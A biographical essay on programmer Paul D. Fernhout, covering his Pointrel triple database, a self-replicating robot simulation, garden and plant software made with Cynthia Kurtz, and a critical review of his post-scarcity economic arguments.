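# Paul D. Fernhout: independent programmer, simulation-software maker and post-scarcity essayist

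## Education, robotics and the Pointrel database, from the 1980s

Paul D. Fernhout is an American independent programmer and essayist. Since the early 1980s he has worked on and off on Pointrel, a database that stores knowledge as small linked facts. In the 1990s he and Cynthia Kurtz wrote a garden simulator. His essays and mailing-list posts are about post-scarcity, a condition in which most goods are so cheap to make that nobody needs to ration them by income. Nearly all the available information about his early years comes from his own recollections, most written between 2000 and 2011.

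### Stony Brook, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon

Fernhout's first computer was a KIM-1, a single-board machine of the 1970s with one kilobyte of memory. In *On college and space habitats*, a series of posts to a mailing list about space settlement, Fernhout (2008) recalled leaving high school at sixteen, midway through the eleventh grade, to enter college. He did so partly because a change in the law under President Reagan would have reduced his student aid if he had waited. Reagan took office in January 1981 and Fernhout finished his undergraduate thesis in 1985, so he probably started college in 1981 or 1982.

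He began at the State University of New York at Stony Brook and moved to Princeton, where he took a degree in psychology under George A. Miller, one of the founders of cognitive psychology. The Princeton part is well supported, since Fernhout says he attended both universities as an undergraduate and Miller was by then a Princeton professor. His thesis was titled "Why Intelligence: Object, Evolution, Stability and Model".

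The physicist Gerard O'Neill, another of his teachers, wanted people to move into space gradually through commerce. Fernhout wanted to build a single habitat that could copy itself using sunlight and ore from the Moon or asteroids, and O'Neill called him a "dreamer" for it.

Fernhout then spent a year around Hans Moravec's Mobile Robot Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec was a research professor in the university's Robotics Institute, according to the biography *Hans P. Moravec*. Fernhout describes the year as "hanging around", which suggests he was more a visitor than a student or employee. In 2000 he wrote that this was about fifteen years earlier, which places it around 1985.

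He also managed a robotics laboratory at Princeton, worked on a simulation at North Carolina State University, and entered a doctoral programme in ecology and evolution at Stony Brook, which he left with a master's degree. Only the simulation has even an approximate date, 1987. He tried for a doctorate at three or four places and says the system "weeded out" people like him. Most people he met on the East Coast in the late 1980s thought his talk of space settlement and computer information webs was nutty, and even when he found a willing adviser, other faculty could make trouble. This is only his side of the story, with no adviser's account to compare it with.

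Island biogeography, a theory from ecology, shifted his thinking from a single self-sufficient habitat to a network of them that would exchange people, information and a few specialised goods. The theory holds that an island's size and its distance from the mainland govern how many species live there.

### The robots that ate each other

The North Carolina program simulated robots that copy themselves. Fernhout wrote it in ZetaLisp, a Lisp dialect, on a Symbolics workstation. He described it in a comment on quaith's Slashdot story *Evolving Robots Learn To Prey On Each Other* (2010). The robots were on a flat surface among loose parts. A robot built itself up from the parts, then cut itself into two copies.

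The first time this worked, one robot began to cannibalise the other to rebuild itself, which Fernhout had not intended. A robot that takes parts wherever it finds them will also take them from its twin, unless the program lets it distinguish its twin from other sources of parts. Fernhout added a sense of "smell" that stopped robots from taking parts from their offspring. The robots did not evolve, so the cannibalism did not result from competition over generations.

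Fernhout wrote that, to his knowledge, this was the first two-dimensional simulation of self-replicating robots working from a sea of parts. Elsewhere he has claimed more loosely that it was possibly the first simulation of cannibalistic self-replicating robots. An older program weakens that claim. Taylor (2023), in *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators*, recounts how Fred Stahl, a mathematics student at Wayne State University in Detroit, completed an "artificial universe" on an IBM 650 in February 1960. It was a ring of 1,350 ten-digit words of memory. Stahl's creature was a short program that moved along the ring, counted each non-zero word it met as food, and copied itself once it had eaten as many words as it contained. The first creature produced a second, which ate its half-finished sibling and later killed its parent by eating part of it. The second creature turned out to be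 a mutant that could not reproduce.

Self-copying programs that ate others of their kind therefore existed some 27 years before Fernhout's. But Stahl's were strings of code on a line and did not assemble bodies from components. Richard Laing's proposals of 1975 to 1977 are closer to that. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes them as a hybrid in which strings of cells slide against one another and construct more strings. Neither precedent contradicts the narrow claim about robots building themselves from loose parts in two dimensions, but Fernhout is the only source for it.

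In 1988 he presented the simulation at a workshop on AI and simulation in Minnesota. He told the audience that destructive robots had been easy to make and that cooperative ones would be much harder. A major from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, patted him on the back and told him to "keep up the good work". Fernhout has never been sure whether the major meant the destructive robots or the cooperative ones.

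He then left the field. His explanation, in a message of 2000 that he quoted again in 2008, is that self-replicating robots had come to look quite feasible to him and he did not want to speed them along. He preferred to work on self-replicating habitats, in space, in water or on land, that might help people survive. By 2000 he thought the process unstoppable and had fewer qualms about hastening it a little, if the result might be refuges for humans. (His later view of AI danger puts more weight on the purposes for which people build machines.)

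The message ties the decision to the Carnegie Mellon year, around 1985, but the simulation came two years later, so the break was either gradual or later than he remembered. Principle was probably not his only reason. When a younger member of the list asked in 2008 what had stopped him from designing the machines for such a habitat, Fernhout blamed years of thinking he needed a doctorate, years of letting himself be exploited for vague future rewards, perfectionism, and the price of computers. He did not mention the danger.

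### Pointrel

Pointrel is older than the robots and has outlasted them. It is a kind of semantic network, a store of knowledge made of concepts joined by named relations. Sowa (1987) notes in *Semantic Networks* that philosophers, psychologists and linguists used such networks long before programmers built them for artificial intelligence and machine translation. Fernhout coined the name from "pointer" and "relation" after hearing a talk on Lisp, which is short for "list processing", and concluding that he cared more about relations than lists. He dates this to around 1983 in *Paul Fernhout*, his personal page on the C2 wiki, but the Pointrel home page has 1982.

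The unit of storage is the triple, which Fernhout at first called a triad. It holds one fact in three parts: a thing (A), a relation (B), and a value or second thing (C). "Fluffy weight 20kg" is a triple. A program can look up a fact by any of its parts, leaving the unknown part blank. Suppose the database also holds "Fluffy teeth pointy" and, added later, "Fluffy teeth nasty":

| What the program supplies | What it gets back |
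|---|---|
| Fluffy, weight, ? | 20kg |
| ?, weight, 20kg | Fluffy |
| Fluffy, ?, 20kg | weight |
| Fluffy, teeth, ? (latest match) | nasty |
| Fluffy, teeth, ? (all matches) | pointy, nasty |

With an ordinary programming dictionary, a program can answer only the first of these questions directly. It can look up a value by its name, but to find a name from a value it has to search every entry.

Pointrel also never overwrites anything. For example, if a wiki page's text is "Foo", the database holds the triple "Page-10 has-contents Foo". When someone changes the text to "Bar", the program adds "Page-10 has-contents Bar". A lookup on "Page-10 has-contents" then returns both values, Bar and then Foo if the newest comes first. The wiki displays Bar, and Foo remains as the page's history, so the wiki doesn't need a separate system for keeping old versions.

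This leaves some ambiguity. "Bar" replaces "Foo", but "nasty" might be an addition to "pointy", and the stored triples look the same in both cases, so the program that reads them has to know which is meant. In 2011 design notes in *Pointrel Wiki*, Fernhout suggested using an asterisk to mark relations that can have several values. Deletion also relies on convention. Pointrel has no delete function, so a program adds a triple such as "object-36 deleted true", and every other program must be written to respect it. To remove something for good, the owner copies only the wanted parts into a new archive.

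Pointrel adds a fourth field to the triple, the context, which lets a program ignore facts that belong to another project. A transaction groups related triples, and in the 2011 notes it includes an identifier, a timestamp, the authors, the licences and a digital signature. The timestamps show which of two values is later. Earlier versions already supported all of these except the signatures. Fernhout includes licences, which is unusual for a database, because he thinks that by default people take a substantial risk if they do much with someone else's content, so each contribution should come with a statement of what others may do with it.

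Fernhout does not claim to have invented the triple. IBM and other companies worked with triples in the 1970s and 1980s, and he thinks he may have skimmed William Kent's *Data and Reality* (about 1978) in his early teens. In *William Kent's book "Data & Reality" / Tuplespaces*, Fernhout (2000) called his system a simpler variant of Kent's. He showed how such a system would record that the computing pioneer Doug Engelbart works at the Bootstrap Institute. One numbered node stands for Engelbart, another for the institute and a third for the relation "works-at", and a triple joins the three numbers. Since a stored relation is also an object, another triple can refer to it and mark it as false. Kent's model could also represent facts with more than three parts, such as a firm shipping gravel from Iowa to Ohio, by combining triads.

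The triple later became a web standard in RDF, the Resource Description Framework, which names the three parts subject, predicate and object. Fernhout finds those names confusing and prefers object, attribute and value, but the structure is the same. He concedes that RDF made his own work "in a social sense obsolete". Pointrel also has a rule about time, whereas an RDF graph is an unordered set of triples and does not on its own record that Bar came after Foo.

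In SQL, the usual language of business databases, the designer of a table declares its columns in advance, and the database can reject a row that does not fit them. Nothing in Pointrel would stop a program from storing "Fluffy weight beige". Fernhout describes a tension between "flexibility and floppiness", since triples can take in any new sort of fact at any time, while tables make clear what to expect of the data. He grants that people who handle money want the boring and predictable kind, but thinks triples suit the rest of life, where needs change and nobody knows the columns beforehand. In 2000 he wrote more bluntly about the drawback, saying that in Kent's model the integrity of the data depends very heavily on the code that handles it. This is also true of Pointrel, as the deletion flag shows.

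By January 2000 Fernhout had written versions of Pointrel in C and C++, Pascal, Lisp, Forth, Smalltalk and Python. Implementing triples is one of the first things he does when he learns a new language, and he compares it to a piano exercise. The project went public on 23 May 2000, the registration date on its page at the open-source host SourceForge, *Pointrel Social Semantic Desktop*. The current licence there is the LGPL, a free-software licence that lets anyone run, study, change and share the code. A Python version followed in September 2001 and a Java one in 2009. Fernhout warned users not to trust Pointrel with anything critical and said he didn't do so himself. In 2011, some three decades after he started, he wrote that it was still not done.

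That year he sketched its most ambitious use, a wiki with no central server. Each reader would hold a complete copy, so the pages would survive if any one machine failed. One user picks a unique identifier for the wiki and announces it. The pages are triples. To open the SandBox page, a second user's software gathers all the transactions, finds the object with that name, checks that it belongs to the right wiki, and fetches its latest contents. To edit the page, the second user publishes a new triple, ideally signed, and other readers may ignore signers they distrust.

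The 2009 Java version already had some of the necessary features, including file names that contain a hash, an identifying code computed from the file's contents. But Fernhout acknowledged that junk piles up, vandals can ask everyone to delete good files, and deleted files can return when someone's old copy synchronises. The owner of a central server can deal with all of these problems in one place. He concluded that this approach was probably not a better way to run a wiki, and that its appeal was in bringing wiki-style collaboration to other kinds of software.

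### Did Pointrel help to prompt WordNet?

As an undergraduate, Fernhout wanted to build a human-level AI out of Pointrel triads on a Commodore PET, an early home computer, a plan he later called absurd. The computer's unreliable ten-megabyte hard disk came from Miller, who gave it up after it destroyed a document he was writing to a deadline. Fernhout talked to Miller about networks of concepts for a couple of years. As Fernhout was graduating, Miller started WordNet, a database that links English words by their meanings and became a standard tool of language research. Fernhout suggests that his enthusiasm may "very slightly" have helped to inspire it.

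The timing fits, since work on WordNet began at Princeton in 1985, the year of the thesis. The resemblance between the two systems is much weaker evidence. WordNet groups synonyms into sets and links the sets by a few fixed relations, such as "is a kind of" and "is a part of", whereas Pointrel lets the user define any relation. They share the general idea of a semantic network, but psychologists had that idea long before either project, so Miller probably did not need to learn it from a student. Fernhout, then an undergraduate, may still have nudged Miller towards the project, but establishing that would require testimony from Miller or a colleague, and Fernhout offers none. He credits Miller with the idea, the design and all the hard work, and accepts that Miller might well have made WordNet without ever meeting him.

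## Garden, plant and story software made with Cynthia Kurtz

Fernhout met Cynthia Kurtz in the doctoral programme at Stony Brook, which she also left with a master's degree. She became his wife and business partner. As Kurtz-Fernhout Software, they spent much of the 1990s on Garden with Insight, a simulator meant to teach people to garden more sustainably in their backyards. By their own count, it took more than six person-years of work.

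They worked together on most of the design and divided the rest. Fernhout wrote most of the low-level code, the general architecture, the undo and file systems, the graphical display and the 3D "turtle" that draws the plants. Kurtz did most of the translation of EPIC, the US Department of Agriculture model on which they based the garden. She also did most of the work on flowering and fruiting, the plant-drawing algorithm, the windows, the artwork, the music and the documentation. This is the couple's own account, quoted in *Digging Into PlantStudio, a Bit Late* (2024), an essay by the designer of the whiteboard application Kinopio.

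### How EPIC grows a plant

EPIC originally stood for Erosion/Productivity Impact Calculator. The department's scientists built it to predict how soil loss affects harvests, and in 1985 they used it to analyse about 500,000 combinations of crop, tillage and conservation method across the United States. EPIC calculates daily weather, the water and nutrients in each soil layer, and crop growth, one day at a time. *The EPIC Crop Growth Model* (Williams, Jones and colleagues, 1989) sets out the equations for the crop.

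A plant's progress towards maturity depends on warmth, which EPIC counts in heat units. The units for one day are the average of the high and low temperatures, minus a base temperature at or below which the crop does not grow:

heat units = (high + low) / 2 − base

A day with a high of 26°C and a low of 14°C averages 20°C. The base for corn is 8°C, so the day adds 12 units. A crop with that base that needs 1,500 units would take 125 such days to mature. A day with a high of 12°C and a low of 2°C averages 7°C, which is below the base, so it adds nothing.

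Dividing the total so far by the 1,500 units required gives an index that runs from 0 at planting to 1 at maturity. Other parts of the model use this index to time the plant's development. Roots reach their full depth at 0.4, which is day 50 in this example, and grain crops put on most of their yield in the second half of the season. The number of units required differs between varieties and places, and for corn it ranged from 1,020 at Mandan, North Dakota, to 2,835 at Yuma, Arizona.

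It is not known whether Garden with Insight uses this formula unchanged. The makers say their simulation is based on EPIC, and Kurtz could have simplified or adjusted an equation when translating it.

Light limits how much a plant can grow in a day. In EPIC, plants intercept about 48% of the usable light when their total leaf area equals the area of ground beneath them. With three times the leaf area, they intercept about 86%. The model converts the intercepted light into potential growth at a rate specific to the crop, then reduces that growth to account for stress.

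The five stress factors are water, nitrogen, phosphorus, temperature and aeration. Each runs from 0, which stops growth, to 1, which does not hinder it. The water factor is the amount of water the roots can extract divided by the amount the plant could use. The nitrogen factor is 1 when the plant contains its ideal amount and falls to 0 when it contains half of that. Aeration becomes a problem when the soil is nearly saturated, so a gardener can also overwater.

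EPIC multiplies the day's potential growth by only the lowest factor. Suppose the water factor is 0.5, the nitrogen factor is 0.8 and the other three are 1. The plant then grows at half its potential rate, and fertiliser does not help. If the gardener waters the bed and the water factor rises to 1, growth rises to 80% of potential. Nitrogen is now the lowest factor, so fertiliser helps.

Beans and other legumes can also take nitrogen from the air, but they fix less of it as nitrate builds up in the soil, and none above a certain level. Heavy fertilising therefore replaces nitrogen the plants would have fixed themselves. A gardener can learn these lessons from a simulation without losing a real growing season.

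EPIC was still an odd starting point for simulating a backyard garden. According to the user manual from Texas A&M, where the model is now maintained, it treats an area of up to about 100 hectares as having the same weather, soil and management throughout. Its 1989 crop list includes corn, potatoes and peas but no tomatoes, lettuce or carrots. However, EPIC uses the same equations for every crop and only the numbers differ, so adding a vegetable mostly means finding values for it.

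EPIC also doesn't model individual flowers or fruits. It estimates the harvest as a share of the plant's weight above ground, normally half for corn. That is enough for studying farm yields but not for drawing flowers and fruits, which is probably why Kurtz had to write a separate model of flowering and fruiting. Williams and colleagues compared EPIC's yields with measured harvests of six field crops. Those comparisons support the original model on farmland but don't show how well an adapted version works for a bed of mixed vegetables.

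### Drawing and breeding plants

The turtle is an imaginary pen with a position and a direction. It can turn, and it draws a line as it moves forward. To draw a branch, the program records the turtle's position and direction, moves it along the branch, and then puts it back to continue up the stem.

A stem with two leaves takes only a few instructions. The turtle starts at the soil, facing up, and moves 10 units. The program records this position. The turtle turns 90 degrees to the side, moves 4 units to draw a leaf, and returns to the recorded position, facing up again. It then rolls a quarter-turn about the stem, so that the second leaf will point in a different direction from the first, moves up another 10 units and repeats the steps for drawing a leaf. Left and right turns are enough for a flat drawing, but in three dimensions the turtle must also tilt and roll, or every leaf would lie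 in one plane.

Fernhout's engine carried out such movements, and Kurtz's algorithm determined which ones made a particular plant. They wrote the plant-drawing part for the garden simulator, but people who tried it liked the plant designer so much that they played with that instead of gardening, so the couple released it separately as PlantStudio.

PlantStudio models herbaceous (non-woody) plants, such as wildflowers, vegetables and grasses. The user sets parameters for a plant's structure and growth, and the program can show the plant at any age from seedling to fruit. Instead of setting every parameter, beginners can use a ten-step wizard that asks about features such as stems, leaves and flowers, with a small drawing for each choice. Pictures also show the options for unfamiliar terms such as "inflorescence", the arrangement of flowers on a stem.

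Users can also make plants with the breeder. The user selects one or more parents, then sets how closely the offspring should resemble them and the amount of random mutation. The program produces variations, and the user chooses among them. The program has no measure of fitness, so the plants evolve towards whatever the user likes. This suits the couple's view, reported in a profile of Fernhout on the website World Transformed, that equating evolution with progress is a common mistake.

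Users can export finished plants to other programs. Wernli's *Plant Studio 2*, a page for makers of computer-generated images, lists six 3D export formats, including those of 3D Studio, AutoCAD and the ray-tracing program POV-Ray. Artists placed the plants in landscapes made with programs such as Bryce and retouched the results in Photoshop. This use had little to do with teaching sustainable gardening, but it gave the software a second set of users.

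### Debts, prices and licences

The last release of PlantStudio came out in 2002 for Windows 95 and the later versions then available. Its makers later wrote that they had borrowed money to "finish it and free it", then spent years working for other people to repay the loans with interest. They gave no amount, and no outside record of the business has been found.

PlantStudio originally ran for ten hours before the user had to register. The makers later dropped the charge and published a registration code that anyone can enter, under the name "PlantStudio is now free". "Free" here refers to the price, since a registration code does not give users the rights that come with a free software licence.

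The World Transformed profile describes Garden with Insight, the couple's garden simulator, as free and open source. PlantStudio's source code has also been public, in a repository listed on Fernhout's GitHub page, pdfernhout. What people may do with that code depends on its licence. The page also lists a version of StoryHarp, a tool for writing interactive fiction, that runs on current web technology.

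PlantStudio has continued to gain users without new releases. The Illinois State Museum built a lesson around it for pupils aged about nine and up. The pupils photograph a plant or find a picture of one, then spend an hour at the computer trying to reproduce it by adjusting the parameters. The exercise is meant to teach the names of a plant's parts and how they fit together.

The 2024 design essay is by someone who had kept a screenshot of PlantStudio for about five years, assuming it was a mock-up made to look nostalgic. After learning that the program was real, the designer ran it on a Mac using software that imitates Windows, and after a while made a presentable garden. The essay praises the illustrated buttons, the long explanatory labels and the use of colour to connect related screens. Its main complaint is that the wizard shows no preview of the plant while the user makes choices.

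The essay also suggests that PlantStudio might have survived as a game, a "SimGarden" like SimCity. But Garden with Insight was already close to that, and people neglected it in favour of the plant designer. A better game might have held their attention, though the couple's experience gives little reason to expect it. The museum lesson and the essay are good evidence that PlantStudio can teach some botany and that its interface has aged well. Neither shows whether the garden simulator made anyone a better gardener, which was the original purpose.

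### From plants to stories

The couple used evolution again in EvoJazz, a program for creating new musical phrases. The World Transformed profile lists it among their free tools but gives no price or licence. Their later work moved from simulation towards sensemaking, in which a group gathers and compares information or stories to understand its situation. This was Kurtz's field, as she had worked on storytelling in organisations and communities since 1999.

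Futurelab's *Your Voices Needed to Help a Worthy Project* (2008) announced Rakontu, whose name is Esperanto for "tell a story". It was to be free and open source software that would let communities collect their members' experiences and use them to settle conflicts and make decisions. Kurtz built it over part of 2009, using up years of savings, and ended the project in the summer of 2010. She described the results in *Steal these ideas* (2010), on her blog Story Colored Glasses. She writes of the first version as her own project, and it is unclear whether Fernhout contributed. According to the World Transformed profile, the two worked on a second version together.

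Rakontu was for small groups with a reason to talk. When members read a story, they could reply with their own version of the events or with another story it brought to mind, and record why the two belonged together. Over time these links would form a web that others could follow. Tellers and readers could also answer questions about each story, such as how they felt about it and why someone had told it. If a story was contentious, the different answers would show where the group disagreed.

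Kurtz wanted people to share experiences, not to perform for an audience. As a rough measure of the difference, she divided the number of comments expressing thanks or sympathy by the number passing judgement, such as "amazing" or "ridiculous". She had seen the highest ratios in quiet, long-standing groups whose members helped one another through difficulties.

By her own account, Rakontu did not achieve this. Members typed their stories into a form, and she found herself polishing her prose every day. She had tried to make the ratings about usefulness instead of popularity, but people treated them as a ranking, and a points system for active members became another. She advised anyone reusing the ideas to hide the scores and keep the questions. She was happier with the links, which she used constantly to navigate the collection.

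These findings come from a very small trial. Only a few people answered the questions, and Kurtz was the only one who really used the roles she had designed, such as curator and guide. Her admission that the ratings failed carries some weight because she had good reason to want them to work. The successes are more tentative. For instance, she hoped that a group's critical answers would weigh down an offensive story without anyone having to delete it, but acknowledged that she had no proof. She also thought a motivated group could do much the same by email, with someone copying the answers into a spreadsheet, or with printed stories sorted into piles.

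She regretted the time she had spent rebuilding ordinary features such as permissions, private messages and spam control. The couple's next documented program, *NarraFirma* (Kurtz and Fernhout, 2015), avoided some of this work because it can run as an add-on to WordPress, the widely used website software. They published the add-on in October 2015.

NarraFirma is a companion to Kurtz's textbook *Working with Stories*. It guides a group through planning a project, collecting stories and answers to questions, looking for patterns, discussing them, acting on the results, and returning the stories to the community. For example, a town that wanted to understand why people avoid its clinic could use NarraFirma to write the questions, gather residents' accounts of their visits, chart the answers, and prepare a meeting where residents discuss the patterns.

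The couple divided the work much as they had on the garden. According to NarraFirma's help pages, Kurtz designed the application and its interface, and Fernhout designed the system for storing and retrieving data. He also wrote most of the first version's code, according to the project's technical introduction, *A browser-based single-page application to support "grounding actions in stories"*. NarraFirma is free software under the GPL, version 2 or later, and Kurtz holds the trademark on the name.

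Fernhout's storage system is a form of Pointrel. When someone changes a project, the program sends the change to the server as a small message, and the server stores it and passes it on to anyone else working on it. Several people can therefore edit at once, and there is no "save" button. Despite Fernhout's earlier warning about critical data, Pointrel stores other people's research here, which makes this its most practical use on record. Kurtz has maintained the program since its first release. The latest listed update, version 1.6.13, is dated 27 April 2026.

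## Mailing lists and post-scarcity economics, from the 2000s

Fernhout set out many of his economic ideas in long mailing-list posts. Between 2008 and 2010 he wrote mainly on two lists. One was Open Manufacturing, for people interested in making physical goods from designs and production knowledge that anyone may use and improve. Its Google Groups archive lists 2,881 conversations. The other was the research list of the P2P Foundation, which Michel Bauwens founded to study peer production, in which people make things together without a company directing them.

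World Transformed reports that Fernhout also took his ideas to forums popular with transhumanists, who want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds. He told members that many of them combined 21st-century technology with unexamined 19th-century economics. His only known post on such a list is about open space projects. In *The International Open Space Initiative* (2009), Bryan Bishop, a fellow member of Open Manufacturing, forwarded it to what appears to be a transhumanist list.

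### OpenVirgle and OSCOMAK

In April 2008 Google and Virgin announced Project Virgle, a plan to settle Mars, as an April Fool's joke. The joke had a real discussion list, which Fernhout joined. That August, in Scottyoman's thread *So, Project Virgle is dead* (2008), he reviewed it as though it were a failed engineering project. He preferred asteroids to Mars, because some pass within days' flight of Earth and asteroid material could make habitats with thousands of times Earth's surface area. He also disliked the idea of a company owning every patent and copyright its settlers produced, and pointed out that anyone it fired would go "out the airlock without a helmet".

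His other complaint was that Google had proposed a launch, though its strength was organising information. He already had a project of that kind, OSCOMAK ("OSCOMAK Semantic Community On Manufactured Artifacts and Know-how"). According to the P2P Foundation's *OSCOMAK* page, its members would build a worldwide store of knowledge about materials, products and manufacturing processes. An entry for a steel bolt, for example, might list the steel rod and the lathe needed to make it, and the entry for the lathe would list its own parts. Software could follow these links to work out everything a settlement must bring or make to have bolts. A town on Earth that wanted to make more of its own goods could use the same information.

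Fernhout had sent NASA a preliminary proposal in about 1998. The agency didn't fund it, and he says he did not pursue it aggressively. He wrote a paper for a 2001 conference on space manufacturing, made a rough prototype around the same time, and by 2004 was calling OSCOMAK "hibernating". Discussion on the Virgle list prompted him to start an OSCOMAK wiki. The wiki supported OpenVirgle, a spin-off whose members wanted to simulate space settlements using free software.

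The two projects produced little. WikiIndex's *Openvirgle wiki* gives the wiki's size as 27 article pages. There was also some code for storing facts as triples, the three-part records that Pointrel uses. In *OpenVirgle Code project update* (2009), Fernhout reported that nothing much had happened recently. He had removed the inactive members from the code project, leaving three people including himself, and said that activity had mostly moved to the Open Manufacturing list. He was spending his own programming time on Pointrel.

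Fernhout thought such a collection needed a critical mass of information, after which volunteers would take over, as they had with Wikipedia. In August 2008 he estimated that reaching that point would take several full-time people a couple of years. But when Bishop suggested applying for a NASA grant, in the thread *NASA gathering synergy-driven Moon colonization ideas* (2008), Fernhout asked what the group needed money for. He expected money to set members against each other and had no interest in running an organisation, though he conceded that funding would almost certainly speed up the work. He also noticed that only certain universities could apply, so the group would have needed an academic willing to lead the project.

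He returned to the problem the following May in Matlock's thread *What does the community want to do with openmanufacturing.org* (2009). Fernhout had put months of work into considering non-profit organisations but had not formed one, partly because a board can dismiss the founder and redirect the assets. Joseph Jackson, another member, had formed one and supported his caution. Jackson's group won its first grant after about a year and a half, then lost it when a partner university in Brazil withdrew its offer of office space but still wanted 30% of the money. These were sensible reasons to avoid fundraising, but without it OSCOMAK lacked the full-time staff that Fernhout believed it needed.

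Thomas Fledrich raised a more basic difficulty, that drawings are not enough because volunteers can't afford the tools, materials and test sites needed to build hardware. In *Funding open manufacturing standards to promote space habitats* (2010), Fernhout replied that faster computers would let people do more of the testing in simulation. He was confident that if volunteers put a trillion hours into designing a self-copying space habitat, a billionaire or a government would pay a billion dollars, or even ten billion, to launch it.

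A million volunteers giving ten hours a week would need about 1,900 years to do a trillion hours of work, and a hundred million would need 19. Simulation also depends on good data about how real materials and machines behave, which somebody has to collect in a workshop. Fledrich's more modest proposal, a standard database of blueprints and some local workshops making simple hardware, was closer to what the list could do.

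In April 2012 Fernhout wrote that someone had "essentially" just received half a million dollars to do OpenVirgle and OSCOMAK. He wished them luck and called it a good idea. The title of his message, *DARPA Selects Hackerspace Space Program for contract negotiation*, indicates that the parties were still negotiating.

### Who coined "post-scarcity"?

Fernhout had assumed that the anarchist writer Murray Bookchin coined the term "post-scarcity" for the title of his 1971 book, *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*. He changed his mind in June 2009, and wrote in *Louis Kelso and the origin of the term post-scarcity* (2009) that the originator was "apparently" Kelso, an American lawyer best known for inventing the employee stock ownership plan. Kelso wanted to spread capital ownership widely so that people could live partly on the profits from machines as they replaced human labour.

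The evidence for this is thin. Fernhout relied on a 2005 blog entry about nanotechnology, which says that Kelso coined "post-scarcity economy" in the 1950s. The passage he quotes cites no book, article or speech. He noticed that Wikipedia's article on Kelso did not mention the term, and neither of the two Kelso quotations in his post contains it. He also quotes an admiring article that calls Kelso a "post-scarcity visionary", but that is its author's description.

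The attribution of the phrase to Kelso is unconfirmed without a dated passage. An obvious place to look for one is *The Capitalist Manifesto*, which he wrote with the philosopher Mortimer Adler in 1958. Bookchin's title is the earliest dated use in the post. Kelso has a better claim to an early version of the idea, because in 1964 he called full employment an "absurd institution" for an age of automation.

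The same post uses two figures to argue that ordinary economic forecasts already imply a post-scarcity world. World product per person was about $10,500 in 2008, and the highest projection from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for 2100 was about $140,000. That is a 13-fold rise over 92 years:

(140,000 / 10,500)^(1/92) − 1 ≈ 2.9% a year

However, the second figure is in 2000 dollars, and the first appears to be in 2008 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about a quarter between those years, so $10,500 in 2008 was worth roughly $8,400 in 2000 dollars. Correcting for this increases the projected rise to nearly 17-fold, or 3.1% a year. But $140,000 was the top of the range, and another forecast in the post, which extends the growth rate since 1850, gives only $70,000 per person.

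Fernhout asked who would want a conventional job in such a world, when a fraction of that income would be enough to live well. But that income is an average, and the money might not be shared evenly. Most Americans who earned $140,000 in 2009 also kept working, partly to compete for houses and schools. People would still compete for the best ones if everyone had that income.

### Would one free good make the others free?

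According to World Transformed's summary, Fernhout claims that when the price of one core good, such as computing, falls towards zero, it pulls down the prices of all other major goods. In *Five Interwoven Economies* (2011), he similarly wrote that cheaper energy would make everything else cheap.

He sometimes describes the result as a "divide by zero" error in economics. The amount of a good that someone can buy is their income divided by its price, which is undefined when the price is zero. This is less of a problem for economics than it sounds, because it means that money no longer limits how much people take, as with seawater at the beach.

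The claim about other prices is partly true, because every product uses other products. Suppose a chair costs $100 to make: $10 for energy, $30 for materials, $40 for labour and $20 for rent. Free energy cuts the cost to $90. If energy also accounts for half the cost of the materials, the total falls to $75. For the price to fall much further, the cheap good has to replace labour and land too. Cheap computing can do this where it lets a machine take over someone's work, so it is more likely than cheap energy to lower prices widely.

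The computers Fernhout owned grew about a million-fold in capacity for the same price over three decades, but by 2011 this had not pulled down American college fees and medical bills, which had risen faster than prices in general. The economist William Baumol had explained in the 1960s why this happens. When factory workers produce more per hour, their wages rise, and schools and hospitals must raise pay too or lose staff. A teacher still needs an hour to teach an hour's class, so the class becomes more expensive compared with factory goods.

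Fernhout answered that human-like robots would eventually provide services to most people, and that most human contact has never been part of the paid economy. The claim therefore depends on machines that can do nearly all paid work, in which case prices would fall because machines had replaced labour generally. His answer also leaves out people who want a human teacher or nurse and are willing to pay for one.

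Land is an even harder problem for the argument. If people spend less on manufactured goods, they have more money left to bid for a house in a popular place. Fernhout's space habitats could add living space, but not near a particular city or lake. Other inputs can also become scarcer. In the 2011 post, he remarks that a supposed cold-fusion device that used nickel might, if it worked, send nickel prices "into the sky for a time".

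### Are human wants unlimited?

A further objection is that people will always want something else, so scarcity never ends. Bauwens had passed on this argument from Andy Robinson, who attributed it to defenders of capitalism. Fernhout replied in a message that Bauwens reposted in *More on the Supply and Demand Curve* (2009). He said economists draw the demand curve so that it approaches zero price without reaching it, as if people would always take more of a good when it became cheaper. He thought the curve should reach zero at the quantity beyond which nobody wants more, even for free.

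He imagined giving away iPhones. People would first want perhaps four or five each, or about 30 billion phones, worth $6 trillion at $200 apiece. Next they would take phones apart for components. At 1,000 per person, that would be seven trillion phones, worth $1,400 trillion. Finally they would crush phones to make roads and build houses. Once everyone had a mansion made of iPhones, demand would stop, and the next phone would be worth nothing.

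The example does show that demand for one product has a limit. But at $10,500 per person, the $1,400 trillion is about 20 years of total world output, and a limit that high does little to relieve scarcity.

His point about time is more convincing. Even a free computer takes time to unpack, learn, store and eventually throw away. Fernhout regularly passed up free computers at his local recycling centre. As goods get cheaper, their price matters less than the time they take out of a 24-hour day.

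His other evidence was how the very rich live. Warren Buffett, then worth $37 billion, still lived in the Omaha house he bought in 1957 for $31,500. Bill Gates's house had 66,000 square feet, about 30 times the average new American home, although Fernhout estimated that Gates was 80,000 times as rich as the average family. Floor area understates the difference between the houses, though. Officials valued the Gates property at $125 million, around 500 times the price of a typical new house. Much of the extra value probably comes from its quality and its site above Lake Washington, and few households can have a site like that. Fernhout also observed that the two men used their fortunes more for "social control" than for possessions. But control is also something people want, and not everyone can have it, because one person's control over a company leaves less for others.

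Bauwens answered with an essay by Roberto Verzola, whom he called "our in-house abundance expert". Verzola defines abundance as being able to afford enough of a good to feel satisfied. Someone who would be content with five pairs of shoes but can afford only two has 40% abundance in shoes. Verzola also quotes the mainstream economist Hal Varian's remark that "you can have too much of nearly anything". Fernhout was therefore wrong to suggest that economics overlooks satiation altogether. Verzola claims only that some consumers have a satiation level for some goods, while Fernhout's argument requires one for nearly all consumers and nearly all goods taken together.

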